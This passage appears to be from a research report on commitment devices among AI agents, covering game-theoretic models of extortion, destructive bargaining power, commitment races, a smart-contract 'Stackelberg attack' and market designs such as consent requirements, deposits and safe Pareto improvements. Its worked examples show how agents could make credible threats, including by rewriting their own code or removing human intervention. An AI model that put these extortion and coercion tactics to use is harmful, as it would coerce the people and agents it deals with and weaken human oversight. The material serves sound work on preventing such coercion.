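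B also needs to believe that paying will end the matter, because A could take the 8 units and then demand more. A second deposit, which A loses if it attacks or makes another demand after B pays, would make the first demand more effective. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It would work better if the attacker could credibly commit to restoring the files.

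The same kind of promise can also rescue a victim. Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner but can't trust the prisoner to keep quiet. The prisoner wants to promise silence but can't make the promise binding. One desperate solution is for the prisoner to confess to something the kidnapper could use as blackmail.

### What the power to destroy does to a bargain

A threat can also influence how two parties share something they both want to produce. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory of bargaining to cover threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and these threats affect the agreement they reach.

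Suppose A and B can earn 20 units from a joint project. If failing to agree would leave both with nothing, Nash's theory gives them 10 each. Now suppose A has bound itself to disable B's system if they fail to agree, which would leave A with −3 and B with −10. Agreement would then make them 33 units better off in total. Splitting this gain equally adds 16.5 to each, so A gets −3 + 16.5 = 13.5 and B gets −10 + 16.5 = 6.5. The threat moves 3.5 units from B to A, half the difference between the harm to B and the harm to A, without A having to carry it out.

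If B can make the same threat, the two effects cancel and both get 10 again. But the ability to do harm may cost something to acquire. If it costs 2 units, the payoffs are:

| | B can threaten | B can't threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **A can threaten** | 8, 8 | 11.5, 6.5 |
| **A can't threaten** | 6.5, 11.5 | 10, 10 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 8 instead of 10.

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studied this kind of waste in a model where two parties claim the same land and can use their labour to make either weapons or goods. Weapons improve a party's position if talks fail, but making them leaves less to share. The paper compared three rules for dividing the land. When the parties were alike, both did best under the rule that gave threats the least direct influence, because they put less labour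 into weapons. When they were very different or the land mattered little, no rule was best for both. In the example above, if threats moved shares by only a quarter of the difference in harm, A would gain 1.75 units from an ability that took 2 units to acquire, and neither party would acquire it.

In Nash's theory, the parties carry out their threats only if talks fail for good. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, let them do damage during the talks. In one example, a union stops maintaining a firm's equipment, and management can gradually switch to technology that requires longer working hours. Each action rules out the agreements that the other side would like best.

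In the model, the parties take turns, and on each turn a party can eliminate a small part of the set of possible agreements and then propose one that remains. If they are dividing a fixed sum, they share it in proportion to their destructive power, so a party that can eliminate twice as much per turn as the other gets two-thirds. They agree at once and destroy nothing, because both can foresee how the destruction would go. Dasgupta and Maskin expect some destruction when the parties are unsure of each other's power, and suggest that strikes may partly be a way of finding out.

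In *Strategic Bargaining with Destructive Power*, Manzini considers a union and a firm that take turns proposing how to divide the firm's profits. Only the union can destroy part of the profits, and it can do so each time the firm rejects its offer, before the firm makes a counter-offer. The profits don't change when the union rejects the firm's offer.

This game has two equilibria in which the parties' choices depend only on how much profit is left. In one, the union never destroys anything and the parties divide the profits as usual. In the other, the union would destroy some of the remaining profits after every rejection. This threat gets the union a larger share, and it is never carried out because the firm accepts the first offer. The table shows the union's share when it makes the first offer. The discount factor is the value now of a unit received one round later, so it is higher when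 the parties are more patient.

| Discount factor | No destruction | Would destroy 1 per cent per rejection | Would destroy 10 per cent per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 55% | 70% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 67% | 92% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 92% | 99% |

Patience normally makes the division more equal, because neither side loses much by waiting. Here the union still loses little when it rejects an offer, but each time the firm rejects one, the union destroys a percentage of the profits. As the discount factor approaches 1, the union's share approaches 100 per cent, however small that percentage is.

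The union carries out its threat to damage profits, even though it hopes to share them, because this keeps the better equilibrium going. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the firm has rejected an offer. If the union destroys a tenth of the profits, it can expect 0.57 units from the firm's next offer. If it doesn't, both sides conclude that it won't do so later either, and it can expect only 0.47.

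This reasoning fails if the union can do damage only a limited number of times. After the last time, the parties would divide what was left in the usual way, so the union would gain nothing by doing that last damage. The last threat is therefore not credible, so neither is the one before it, and so on back to the first. A commitment device could avoid both this problem and the uncertainty about which equilibrium the parties will play. If a contract automatically destroyed a tenth of the profits every time the firm rejected an offer, only the equilibrium that favours the union would remain.

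Other models show that destructive power can make the outcome harder to predict. *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining* (Avery and Zemsky, 1994) links this problem to the ability to burn money during negotiations. In the format game, forward induction left only one outcome when one player could burn money, but in repeated bargaining the same ability can add equilibria. A party may burn money because both parties expect it to get a worse deal if it doesn't.

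In Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), the parties play a separate game in every round that ends without agreement. If they are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, including some where they delay an agreement that would benefit both, even though they are rational and fully informed. But this depends on the separate game, and in some cases the only equilibrium is immediate agreement. In Mauleon and Vannetelbosch's *Bargaining with Endogenous Deadlines* (2001), the parties choose both a deadline and how much they will destroy after it. There is always a single outcome, but it is wasteful when the parties are very patient or can make offers in quick succession.

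### Spending that makes fighting worthwhile

Burning money doesn't change a government's choice between fighting and backing down, but much of what governments spend in a crisis does. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops sinks costs but also ties a government's hands, because it improves the chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive than backing down.

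In Slantchev's model, one state holds some territory and another may try to take it. The holder mobilises first, without knowing how much the challenger values the territory. The challenger then decides how much to mobilise. Either state can still avoid war after that by giving way.

Suppose the territory is worth 90 to the holder and 60 to the challenger, and a war costs each side 5. In the simplest case, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total forces. The holder spends 10 on its forces and the challenger spends 15, so the challenger would win a war with probability 0.6.

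| | Holder | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting, once the money is spent | 0.4 × 90 − 5 = 31 | 0.6 × 60 − 5 = 31 |
| Value of giving way, once the money is spent | 0 | 0 |

Both now prefer to fight, and neither is mistaken about the other. The challenger would have had to spend more than 170 to make the holder give way, far more than the territory is worth to the challenger. The holder could have deterred the challenger by spending about 31 at the start, which would have left the holder with 59, compared with an average of 21 from the war. It spent less because it hoped the challenger cared less about the territory.

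Slantchev uses this sequence to explain how a war can begin when both sides have all the relevant information. They were uncertain when they mobilised, but by the time they fight, their mobilised forces have made war the best choice for both. The penalties for backing down described earlier can have a similar effect.

A stronger motive doesn't always make war more likely in this model. Challengers that value the territory little don't mobilise. Those that value it more may mobilise and attack, while those that value it most may mobilise so much that the holder gives way without a fight. Peace can also use up a lot of resources, since the holder in the example would have had to spend about a third of the territory's value to keep it peacefully.

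AI agents could face the same problem in commerce. A seller's agent that threatens a price war might first buy enough spare capacity to supply the whole market. The purchase would show that the threat was serious, but it would also give the agent a reason to start the price war if its rival didn't give way.

### Why a threat may be easier to believe than a reassurance

The capacity that makes a threat believable can alarm others even when its owner doesn't plan to use it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares two kinds of signaling between states. In reassurance, a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with another's, and a hostile state has a reason to hide its aims. In coercive bargaining, a state tries to show that it cares enough about something to fight for it, and a state that cares little has a reason to exaggerate.

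Yoder argues that reassurance is generally harder, for three reasons:

- A rising power may behave well only because others can still restrain it, so its good behaviour says little about what it will do later. Growing power makes its threats more believable, since it will be better able to fight.
- A resolute state can often send signals that would be costly only for a bluffer, such as accepting a penalty for backing down that it never expects to pay. Many signals of peaceful intent, such as cutting one's forces, leave even an honest state more vulnerable.
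- When a state gives way on one issue, others may not know whether its goals are compatible with theirs or it simply didn't care about that issue. A state that is making threats has a reason to reveal which issues matter most to it, because it wants concessions on those.

The argument is theoretical, and Yoder doesn't claim that reassurance is impossible. It still applies to the problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, because American restraint before gaining a decisive advantage from AI would be weak evidence that the US would show restraint afterwards. This is a reason to prefer measures that would make an attack difficult even after the balance of power had shifted.

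Deposits remove part of the second obstacle, because an honest agent gets its money back without making itself vulnerable. They don't remove the first. A deposit of 2 units deters an agent that could gain 1 unit by cheating, but it no longer deters that agent if it later becomes powerful enough to gain 5.

Threats also need some reassurance. Yoder, following Schelling, notes that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the target believes that stopping will prevent the shot. If the target expects to suffer either way, it does better to resist. The threatening state therefore has to appear willing to fight for what it demands, but not determined to take everything else.

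### A contract whose price depends on other contracts

A smart contract can combine a threat and an assurance in a few lines of code and make both depend on what other agents have committed to do. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, show how one seller could use such a contract to take almost all the value from a trade. They studied blockchain exchanges, where operators take turns adding blocks of transactions and can profit from the trades they include. A trader can wait for a later operator who will take less, but waiting is costly.

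They represent this as a row of vendors selling identical ice lollies along a one-way boardwalk. A buyer starts beside the first vendor and values a lolly there at 1 unit. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lolly from the second vendor is worth 0.9, one from the third 0.81, and so on. Lollies cost the vendors nothing to make.

Without commitments, the first vendor can charge only 0.1. If it charged more, the second vendor could undercut it. At a price of 0.1, the buyer's payoff from the first vendor is 0.9, the same as it would be from the second vendor if its lollies were free.

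Now suppose the first vendor can publish an unchangeable contract that sets its price after reading the other contracts:

| What the others commit to | First vendor's price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one other vendor charges less than 1 | 0 | The buyer takes a free lolly from the first vendor, and no vendor earns anything |
| All the others charge 1, and the buyer agrees to make the first vendor a separate payment of 1 | 0 | The first vendor earns 1 |
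| All the others charge 1, and the buyer doesn't agree to the payment | 1 | The buyer gains nothing from any vendor |

The other vendors can't gain by undercutting, because the first vendor would immediately give its lollies away. The buyer can't gain by going elsewhere, because the other vendors charge the full value. Complying is therefore an equilibrium for all of them, and the first vendor's income rises from 0.1 to 1.

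The contract makes an otherwise empty threat credible. If the second vendor charged 0.5, the first could still sell its lollies for just under 0.55, so it wouldn't want to give them away. The first vendor never has to give anything away if the others comply, so it needs no deposit, only a contract that it can't change.

The buyer and the other vendors get nothing whether or not they comply, so any of them could break the equilibrium by refusing out of spite. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that the first vendor could leave the buyer a small gain and promise the other vendors small payments, perhaps through a lottery. They call the method a Stackelberg attack, after the economic model in which one player commits first and the others respond.

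They judged the attack infeasible on 2024's blockchains, partly because the systems that ran smart contracts supported too few kinds of instruction. They published the attack as a warning about what more capable blockchains might allow.

### Racing to commit first

The first vendor does so well because the others have to respond to a rule it has already fixed. If being first is this valuable, each agent has a reason to bind itself before it knows much about the others. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger for AI systems that choose actions purely by expected consequences. Such a system will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats. Whichever system commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

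*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives an example in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. Neither can immediately check the other's commitment, so both may make these commitments before discovering that their demands are incompatible.

Suppose the resource is worth 100 units, they would split it equally if neither committed, and incompatible demands destroy all of it.

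| | B demands 60 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A stays flexible** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If A could see that B had already committed, it would accept 40. If neither can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 0.2. Both then commit, and destroy the resource, 4 per cent of the time, and each gets 48 units on average. The danger grows with the amount an agent can win by committing successfully. If each could demand 80 and leave the other with 20, each would commit with probability 0.6. They would destroy the resource 36 per cent of the time and average 32 units each.

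If system B knows that system A will back down when their demands are incompatible, B has a reason to demand more, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out. A may therefore prefer a demand that it can't withdraw, even though it might seem safer for each system to withdraw its demand on discovering the conflict.

The advantage of committing first doesn't depend only on timing. Schelling imagined two bargainers who make binding offers by letter. If their letters cross, both may be stuck with incompatible offers. A bargainer who is known to be unreachable has an advantage, because the other's letter can't arrive in time to deter them. For the same reason, an AI agent might deliberately avoid reading another agent's commitments before making its own. If both agents do this, neither learns of the conflict until both have committed.

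Well-intentioned commitments can clash too. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two advanced AI systems that both bind themselves to punish bullying but differ slightly on which demands are reasonable. Suppose they have 100 hours of computing time to share, and A could use all of it but B could use only 50. Nash's rule maximises the product of what they get, so each gets 50 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, also standard, gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, so A gets about 67 hours and B gets 33. If A has committed to the second rule and B to Nash's, their demands total about 117 hours, so each regards the other as the bully.

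Kokotajlo considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Reputation is one reason, since someone who gives in to a bully can expect more bullying. But AI systems may be able to make drastic commitments just by changing their own code, and some may have little to fear from retaliation. Kokotajlo was arguing about possible systems, and didn't estimate how likely such a race is or claim that disaster was the default outcome.

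The argument also assumes that most targets will give in. If many agents refuse threats whatever the consequences, an agent that rushes to commit itself will often have to carry out threats that gain it nothing.

### Committing to refuse

A potential target can try to make itself one of the agents that always refuse. In the extortion example, B could put down a deposit that it loses if it ever pays an extortionist. If A learns of this before making its threat, it can expect B to refuse. A would then lose 3 units by carrying out the threat, so it does better not to make it, and B loses nothing.

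The deposit has to be large enough that paying A and losing the deposit would be worse than suffering the harm of 10. A little over 2 units is enough if A demands 8, but A could ask for less, and the deposit would then have to be larger.

| B's deposit | The most A could successfully demand |
|---|---|
| None | Just under 10 |
| 2.5 | Just under 7.5 |
| 8 | Just under 2 |
| 10 or more | Nothing |

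A small deposit only reduces how much A can extort from B. To remove A's motive for threats altogether, B has to deposit at least as much as it would lose if A carried out the threat, and more if A can find a way to do greater harm.

Removing the ability to comply with a threat avoids this problem. Schelling gave the example of time locks on bank vaults, which stop employees from opening the vault even if someone threatens them. Some lorries carried signs saying that the driver couldn't control the alarm and locks. The police used numbered traffic tickets that they couldn't erase, so if an officer wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver could no longer threaten the officer into dropping the matter. These restrictions only worked if the person making the threat knew about them beforehand, so the lorry's sign had to be visible from outside.

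B's commitment to refuse comes too late if A has already bound itself to carry out its threat. B then has to refuse, A has to carry out the threat, and together they lose 13 units. B may still gain on average by committing. Suppose every extortionist would otherwise demand 8 units and get them. If B commits to refuse, only extortionists who don't know about the commitment or can't back down will still threaten it, and B loses 10 units each time. B does better to commit as long as these make up less than 80 per cent of extortionists.

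B also has to define what it will refuse. A supplier that says "pay more or I'll stop delivering" may be making a threat or may have found a better customer. B will lose useful deals if its program treats every demand like this as extortion. But if the definition is too narrow, an extortionist can reword the demand to fall outside it. The contract that enforces the commitment also has to cover disguised ransoms, such as a payment of 8 units for worthless advice.

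### Do people see automated systems as commitments?

Many of these commitments depend on a machine doing something that its owner would no longer want to do when the time came. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. When switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to make the final decision.

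Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more convincing. They argued that a leader might hesitate to start a nuclear war because of the consequences, but a computer would launch regardless of them unless someone had programmed it to take them into account. They asked British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a future Russian invasion of Estonia. Each person read one version of a Russian warning to NATO countries not to help Estonia in certain ways. Some warnings were vague, while others explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons, either through an automated launch system or by ordinary means.

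Explicit threats, automated or not, were more credible than vague ones and made people more willing to back down. There was weaker evidence that automated threats were more credible or effective than other explicit threats. All three studies found some sign of this, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence as "somewhat inconsistent".

Automated threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Members of the public who read about an automated threat saw Russia as more dangerous than those who read a vague warning did. They also supported military spending more and nuclear disarmament less. The public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, though the Members of Parliament did not. But an extortionist might welcome the fear of an accident, since a target may give in to avoid one as well as to avoid a deliberate attack.

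The participants read about an imaginary crisis and had nothing at stake, so the experiments show how people judge automated threats, not how governments would respond to them. The experiments also do not show how people would judge an AI agent that could reconsider its instructions. Even a fixed launch system can be an incomplete commitment, because people design it, switch it on and may be able to override it.

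Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments may be credible only if people can't intervene, which gives their makers a reason to hand control to AI agents. Doing so makes a false alarm much more dangerous. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a computer error and didn't pass the warning on to his superiors. A system designed to make retaliation certain would not have let him make that decision.

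## Designs that allow promises and restrain threats

The operator of a market for AI agents can decide which commitments to enforce and on what terms. Some terms barely affect an honest promise but make a threat much harder to set up.

### Why one-sided offers can fail

An agent can try to buy cooperation by promising to pay for it. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, let each player make any binding offer of payment before a game, without asking the other player's permission. They test this on a prisoner's dilemma in which two players can each contribute to something that benefits both:

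| | B contributes | B doesn't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A doesn't contribute** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each of two agents promises to pay the other 2 units for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel and each gets 2. An agent that stops contributing gets 4 but still owes 2, which leaves it with the same 2 as before.

But once B has made this offer, A has a better one. A can promise B 1.1 units for every contribution that either of them makes, including A's own. The payoffs become:

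| | B contributes | B doesn't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **A doesn't contribute** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A has made contributing worse for itself than refusing, whatever B does, so it refuses. B can then get 0.1 by contributing or 0 by refusing, so it contributes. A ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3. B could do the same, but the two agents can't both get nearly 3 out of a total of 4, so no pair of definite offers that leads to cooperation is stable. Jackson and Wilkie find that in every equilibrium the players choose their offers at random and waste some of the possible gain.

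The result depends on the payoffs. In the dataset swap, the most A could get by paying B to cooperate while A defects is 2, the same as it gets from mutual cooperation. One-sided offers can therefore just barely support cooperation, and they would fail if an exploiter got 3.1 instead of 3.

An offer of payment can work as a threat. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes two drivers heading for each other. The best outcome overall is for only the first to swerve, which gives the first driver 1 and the second 2. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 units if this happens. The first driver would then lose heavily by swerving, so the second has to swerve, and the first gets 2.

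### Contracts that both sides must accept

A market can prevent this by enforcing only contracts that both agents have accepted. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, give an example that matches the dataset swap except that every payoff is 3 units lower. One agent proposes that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 1.5 units. In the dataset swap, this would give:

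| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant. If either agent rejects the contract, both defect and get 1, so both accept it. A payment of 2.5 would have the same effect in Jackson and Wilkie's game. It would also remove the temptation to add a one-sided offer afterwards, because A could get only 1.5 by leaving B to contribute alone. Jackson and Wilkie suggest another safeguard, a clause that rules out further contracts between the same parties.

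Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent can propose any contract from a wide enough range, every equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible total reward. They also trained groups of two, four and eight agents by trial and error. In one simulation, the agents ate apples that grew only if somebody cleaned a river, and contracts let them pay each other for cleaning. Across the tests, agents with contracts almost always earned more in total than selfish agents without them.

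The proposer can still keep nearly all the gain. A could add a fee of 0.99 units that B pays on signing. Both would then cooperate, and A would end up with 2.99 and B with 1.01. B would accept because it would get only 1 without a contract. If the market capped the fee at 0.5, A would get 2.5 and B would get 1.5, but Christoffersen and colleagues warn that limits on payments may rule out some worthwhile agreements. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't reliably help either, because an agent may use one contract to improve what it would get by rejecting the next.

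Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler contract in which agents share their future earnings. In the dataset swap, each agent would have to give the other just over a third of its earnings, because at exactly a third, an agent that cheats a cooperator keeps 2 of its 3 units, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation. The contract requires someone to verify what each agent earned, but not to judge whether the data is junk.

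In larger groups, players are again tempted to stay out while others bind themselves. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that negotiated contracts are efficient for two players but may not be when more than two can choose whether to take part.

### Can consent stop extortion?

Dafoe and colleagues left open whether devices that need several parties' consent favour cooperation over coercion. The extortion case suggests that they do, though with some large gaps. In that case, A staked 4 units that it would lose if B refused to pay and A then backed down. If the market enforced this contract only with B's consent, B would not give it, and A's threat would be empty again.

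A could respond with a contract that doesn't mention B's choices but makes A lose 4 units unless it disables a certain system by noon. B might then agree to pay A 8 units if it left the system alone, and A would still be 4 units ahead after losing its deposit. To prevent this, the market would have to require consent from anyone the promised action would harm, and a contract's code may not show who that is.

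Geffner and colleagues offer a different safeguard, in which agents add to their commitments in small steps of limited size and continue only while everyone agrees. If the limit is 0.5 units, B can stop the process after A's first step. A then has only 0.5 units at stake, too little to make it carry out a threat that would lose it 3. Agents that both want a deal can keep going. Geffner and colleagues prove that for almost any game with a finite number of options, this process has an equilibrium that reaches the highest total, provided that everyone does better than in the original equilibrium.

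One of their examples shows why the steps are small. Two players get nothing by default but can choose a joint project worth 10 to the first and −3 to the second. The first pledges 1 unit to the second in each of six rounds, which changes the payoffs to 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, both go back to the default. No single step is large enough to make that response irrational.

This process makes agreement possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the players may disagree about how to divide the gain. It restrains A only if A can't post a large deposit elsewhere.

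### Where a lost deposit goes

EigenLayer, a system on Ethereum in which people stake tokens to back outside services, normally burns the tokens it takes as a penalty, but it also lets a service send them to somebody else. EigenCloud's *Redistribution is Live on Mainnet* (2025) describes how Cap, a stablecoin project, planned to use these tokens to protect its coin's holders when borrowers broke their loan terms. But EigenCloud warns in its documentation that redirecting the tokens generally creates an incentive to impose penalties.

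The same problem arises in the dataset swap. Suppose A has deposited 5 units and the referee upholds 10 per cent of false complaints. If A's lost deposit goes to B, B gains 0.5 units on average by falsely complaining about good data. The contract can remove this incentive by charging B more than 0.56 units for each rejected complaint.

B might also cause a real breach, perhaps by withholding a password that A needs to deliver the data. A law article, *A theory of efficient penalty*, attributes a similar argument to Clarkson, Miller and Muris, who opposed enforcing penalty clauses because they reward one party for inducing the other to break the contract. In the swap, B loses 2 units when it sends real data and gets junk. If the contract pays B at most 2 of A's 5 forfeited units and burns the rest, B gains nothing by causing a breach, and A still has 5 units to lose. A smaller charge for failed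 complaints, just over 0.22 units, is then enough to discourage false ones.

Burning the whole deposit removes both temptations, but it also leaves B with little reason to report a real breach. The contract could reward whoever reports it, though A might then report itself under another name. If 60 per cent of a 2-unit deposit goes to the reporter, A gets 1.2 units back and loses only 0.8, less than the 1 unit it gains by cheating. To deter cheating with a 2-unit deposit, the reward has to be less than half the deposit.

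Burning stake also gives thieves less to steal. *Risks of an in-protocol redistribution design* (2025) points out that if a service can redirect stake, an attacker who takes over the service can steal that stake. One attack it analyses begins with a malicious accusation of misconduct against the operators. A committee that can veto penalties could block such a claim, but EigenCloud advises services to finish the whole penalty process before the accused operator can withdraw its stake.

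Where the money goes affects threats differently. Suppose that if B refuses to pay and A backs down, A's extortion contract gives its 4-unit deposit to B instead of burning it. B can commit to returning slightly more than 1 unit if A backs down. A then loses slightly less than 3 units by backing down, compared with 3 by attacking, so it backs down and B keeps almost 3 units. A larger deposit wouldn't help A, because B could return more of it. If the contract burned the deposit, B would have to pay A to back down out of its own money, and with a 12-unit deposit this would cost B more than the 8 units A demanded.

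Jackson and Wilkie use this kind of counter-offer to explain why two players struggle to bind themselves by promising each other money. A neutral third party that holds the deposits makes such counter-offers too expensive. With its help, even the contribution game has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. A third party can strengthen threats for the same reason. Jackson and Wilkie's result assumes that the third party doesn't collude with either player.

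### Rules that added commitments can't change

Even a carefully designed contract may fail when agents can make other commitments outside it. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can commit to strategies beforehand, in any order. Each commitment can depend on the others, as in their later example of the vendor that captured almost all the value of a trade.

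One of their examples of a game that isn't resilient is an extreme version of the extortion case, in which one player gets another's coin by committing to start a nuclear war automatically unless the other player hands it over.

The dataset swap isn't resilient either, but commitments improve its result. A can commit to cooperating on the condition that B does the same, and both then get 2 instead of 1. Resilience is therefore more useful as a test of a market's finished rules than of the problem they are meant to solve. If each agent deposits 2 units and the contract burns the deposit of any agent that defects, mutual cooperation gives each its highest possible payoff. Neither could then gain by threatening the other, so this version is resilient.

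Landis and Schwartzbach prove that testing a game for resilience is PSPACE-hard in general, so no known method stays practical for every large game. But a fast test exists for games between two players who can see all earlier moves. It works backwards from the possible endings to find those that the first player to commit could force on the other by threatening something worse. The game is resilient if neither player would use this power to change the result.

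They also prove that a game that is resilient when some number of players can commit is also resilient when fewer can. The reverse isn't true. In one of their three-player games, a commitment by any one player doesn't affect the outcome, but commitments by two can. Market designers should therefore test their rules assuming that every agent can commit.

Landis and Schwartzbach apply the idea to two escrow contracts. In one, the seller of a digital item publishes its hash, both sides post deposits, and the contract checks the item against the hash if the buyer complains. Suppose the buyer values the item at 10, the price is 6 and the deposit is 1. The seller can commit to send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to complain about the right one. The buyer complies, because it would lose the deposit but still be 3 units ahead, compared with 0 if the trade failed. The seller would do this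 only to hurt the buyer, since it gains nothing itself. If lost deposits went to the seller, it would have a financial motive too.

The other contract is a version of Schwartzbach's scheme, in which a referee who sometimes makes mistakes settles disputes. It is resilient when the deposits are within certain limits. A seller who forced the buyer to make a false complaint would risk losing its own deposit, because the referee might believe the complaint.

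### Making conflict less destructive

Some conflicts will happen whatever a market's rules are. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that makes no player worse off, however the original game would have turned out, so the players don't have to agree on who should win or predict who would.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, describe two countries that dispute part of a newly navigable seaway. Each can send its navy or announce its claim by diplomatic means:

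| | Second announces | Second sends navy |
|---|---|---|
| **First announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **First sends navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If the countries agreed to limit the damage from a war, so that each would lose 4 instead of 10, sending the navy would be less risky. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each would send its navy 43 per cent of the time instead of 23 per cent. The chance of war would rise from 5 to 18 per cent, and each country's average payoff would fall from 1.54 to 1.14.

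Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by changing all the payoffs together. The countries first play a "token game", in which each writes down "navy" or "announce" and both reveal their choices. They have agreed in advance what they will really do after each result. The token game has these payoffs:

| | Second writes "announce" | Second writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| **First writes "announce"** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
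| **First writes "navy"** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which choice is better, so each country has reason to write down what it would otherwise have done. If only one would have sent its navy, that country still gets 5, but the other gets 2 instead of 0. If both would have sent their navies, each loses 4 instead of 10. (The paper's table has −5.5 for this case, but its formula gives −4.)

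The extra value comes from options that the countries wouldn't normally use. Each could claim the whole seaway, including the other's established waters. A country that did this alone would get −10, so by default neither does. But if both claim everything and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1, a total of 7 instead of 5. The winner of the token game has a two-in-three chance of getting the 8, and the loser has a one-in-three chance. After a clash, a coin toss decides between joint control, worth 2 to each, and war. Always choosing joint control would be better once a clash has happened, but it would encourage more clashes.

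Deposits could enforce the agreement because observers can check afterwards what each country wrote, how the random draw came out and whether both countries kept to the result. A country would gain most from breaking the agreement if it had to accept −1 but could get 10 by claiming only the disputed part, so each deposit would have to be more than 11 units.

An earlier version by Oesterheld and Conitzer relied on representatives with altered goals. The countries could limit the damage from war to 4 each but instruct their representatives to act as if it were still 10. This would raise each country's average payoff to 1.86. But a country that secretly told its representative the truth could get 2.92 by always sending its navy, so each side would have to verify the goals of the other's representative. The token game doesn't require this verification, so it is more suitable for AI agents that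 can't read each other's reasoning.

Players can also improve a game by disarming, or giving up certain actions. In the dataset swap, A would take a risk if it alone gave up the ability to send junk, but it could promise to send junk no more than 90 per cent of the time. A would then lose only 0.1 units if B didn't do the same, and both would gain 0.1 if B did. Willis and colleagues note that disarmament can't resolve every social dilemma. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that deciding whether disarmament can safely improve a given game is NP-complete, so the search may become impractical when there are many possible actions. They have a fast method for token games that use random draws.

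All of this assumes that agents play two games the same way if the payoffs differ only in scale. An agent that reacts to the wording, or that has learned to treat token games as harmless, might choose more aggressively and lose the benefit. A safe Pareto improvement also doesn't correct an unfair result. If A would have extorted 8 units from B, B would still hand over the 8 units when the threatened attack is made less destructive, because no one's choices would change.

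### Who sets the rules, and who is left out

Requiring consent doesn't prevent collusion, because the people harmed by collusion aren't parties to the contract. Jackson and Wilkie show that two firms can keep prices at the monopoly level if each promises that, should it undercut that price, it will pay its rival half of the monopoly profit. Both firms would consent to such a contract, so a market operator or regulator would have to look at what the contract does as well as who signed it.

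It may also be unclear who could impose such rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents that meet in open environments with no central authority. A company can restrict its own agents, and a marketplace can refuse to enforce a contract that lacks a signature. Neither can stop an agent from writing the same contract on a public blockchain. A marketplace could exclude agents that do this, but only if it could link the blockchain account to the agent.

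Chan and colleagues propose "oversight layers", which would let a person or another system reject an agent's action, and "rollbacks", which would undo actions afterwards. An operator can review a deposit before it takes effect without weakening the agent's commitment, but a deposit that the operator can take back later does not commit the agent to anything. Chan and colleagues leave open when agents' commitments should be legally enforceable. Courts could help because they can refuse to enforce an agreement made under threat, whereas a smart contract would carry it out.

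## What language-model agents do with commitment devices

Game theory predicts what agents will do if they work out their payoffs and act on them, but language models don't always do this. Several experiments published in 2026 tested how they behave in games with promises, contracts, deposits or pledges.

### Promises that nothing enforces

Models that can only talk are hard to predict. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had four models, each against itself, play 26,880 games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The players exchanged English messages or lists of numbers in some games and couldn't communicate in others. Messages changed the payoffs in most games, but whether they increased or reduced cooperation depended on the model.

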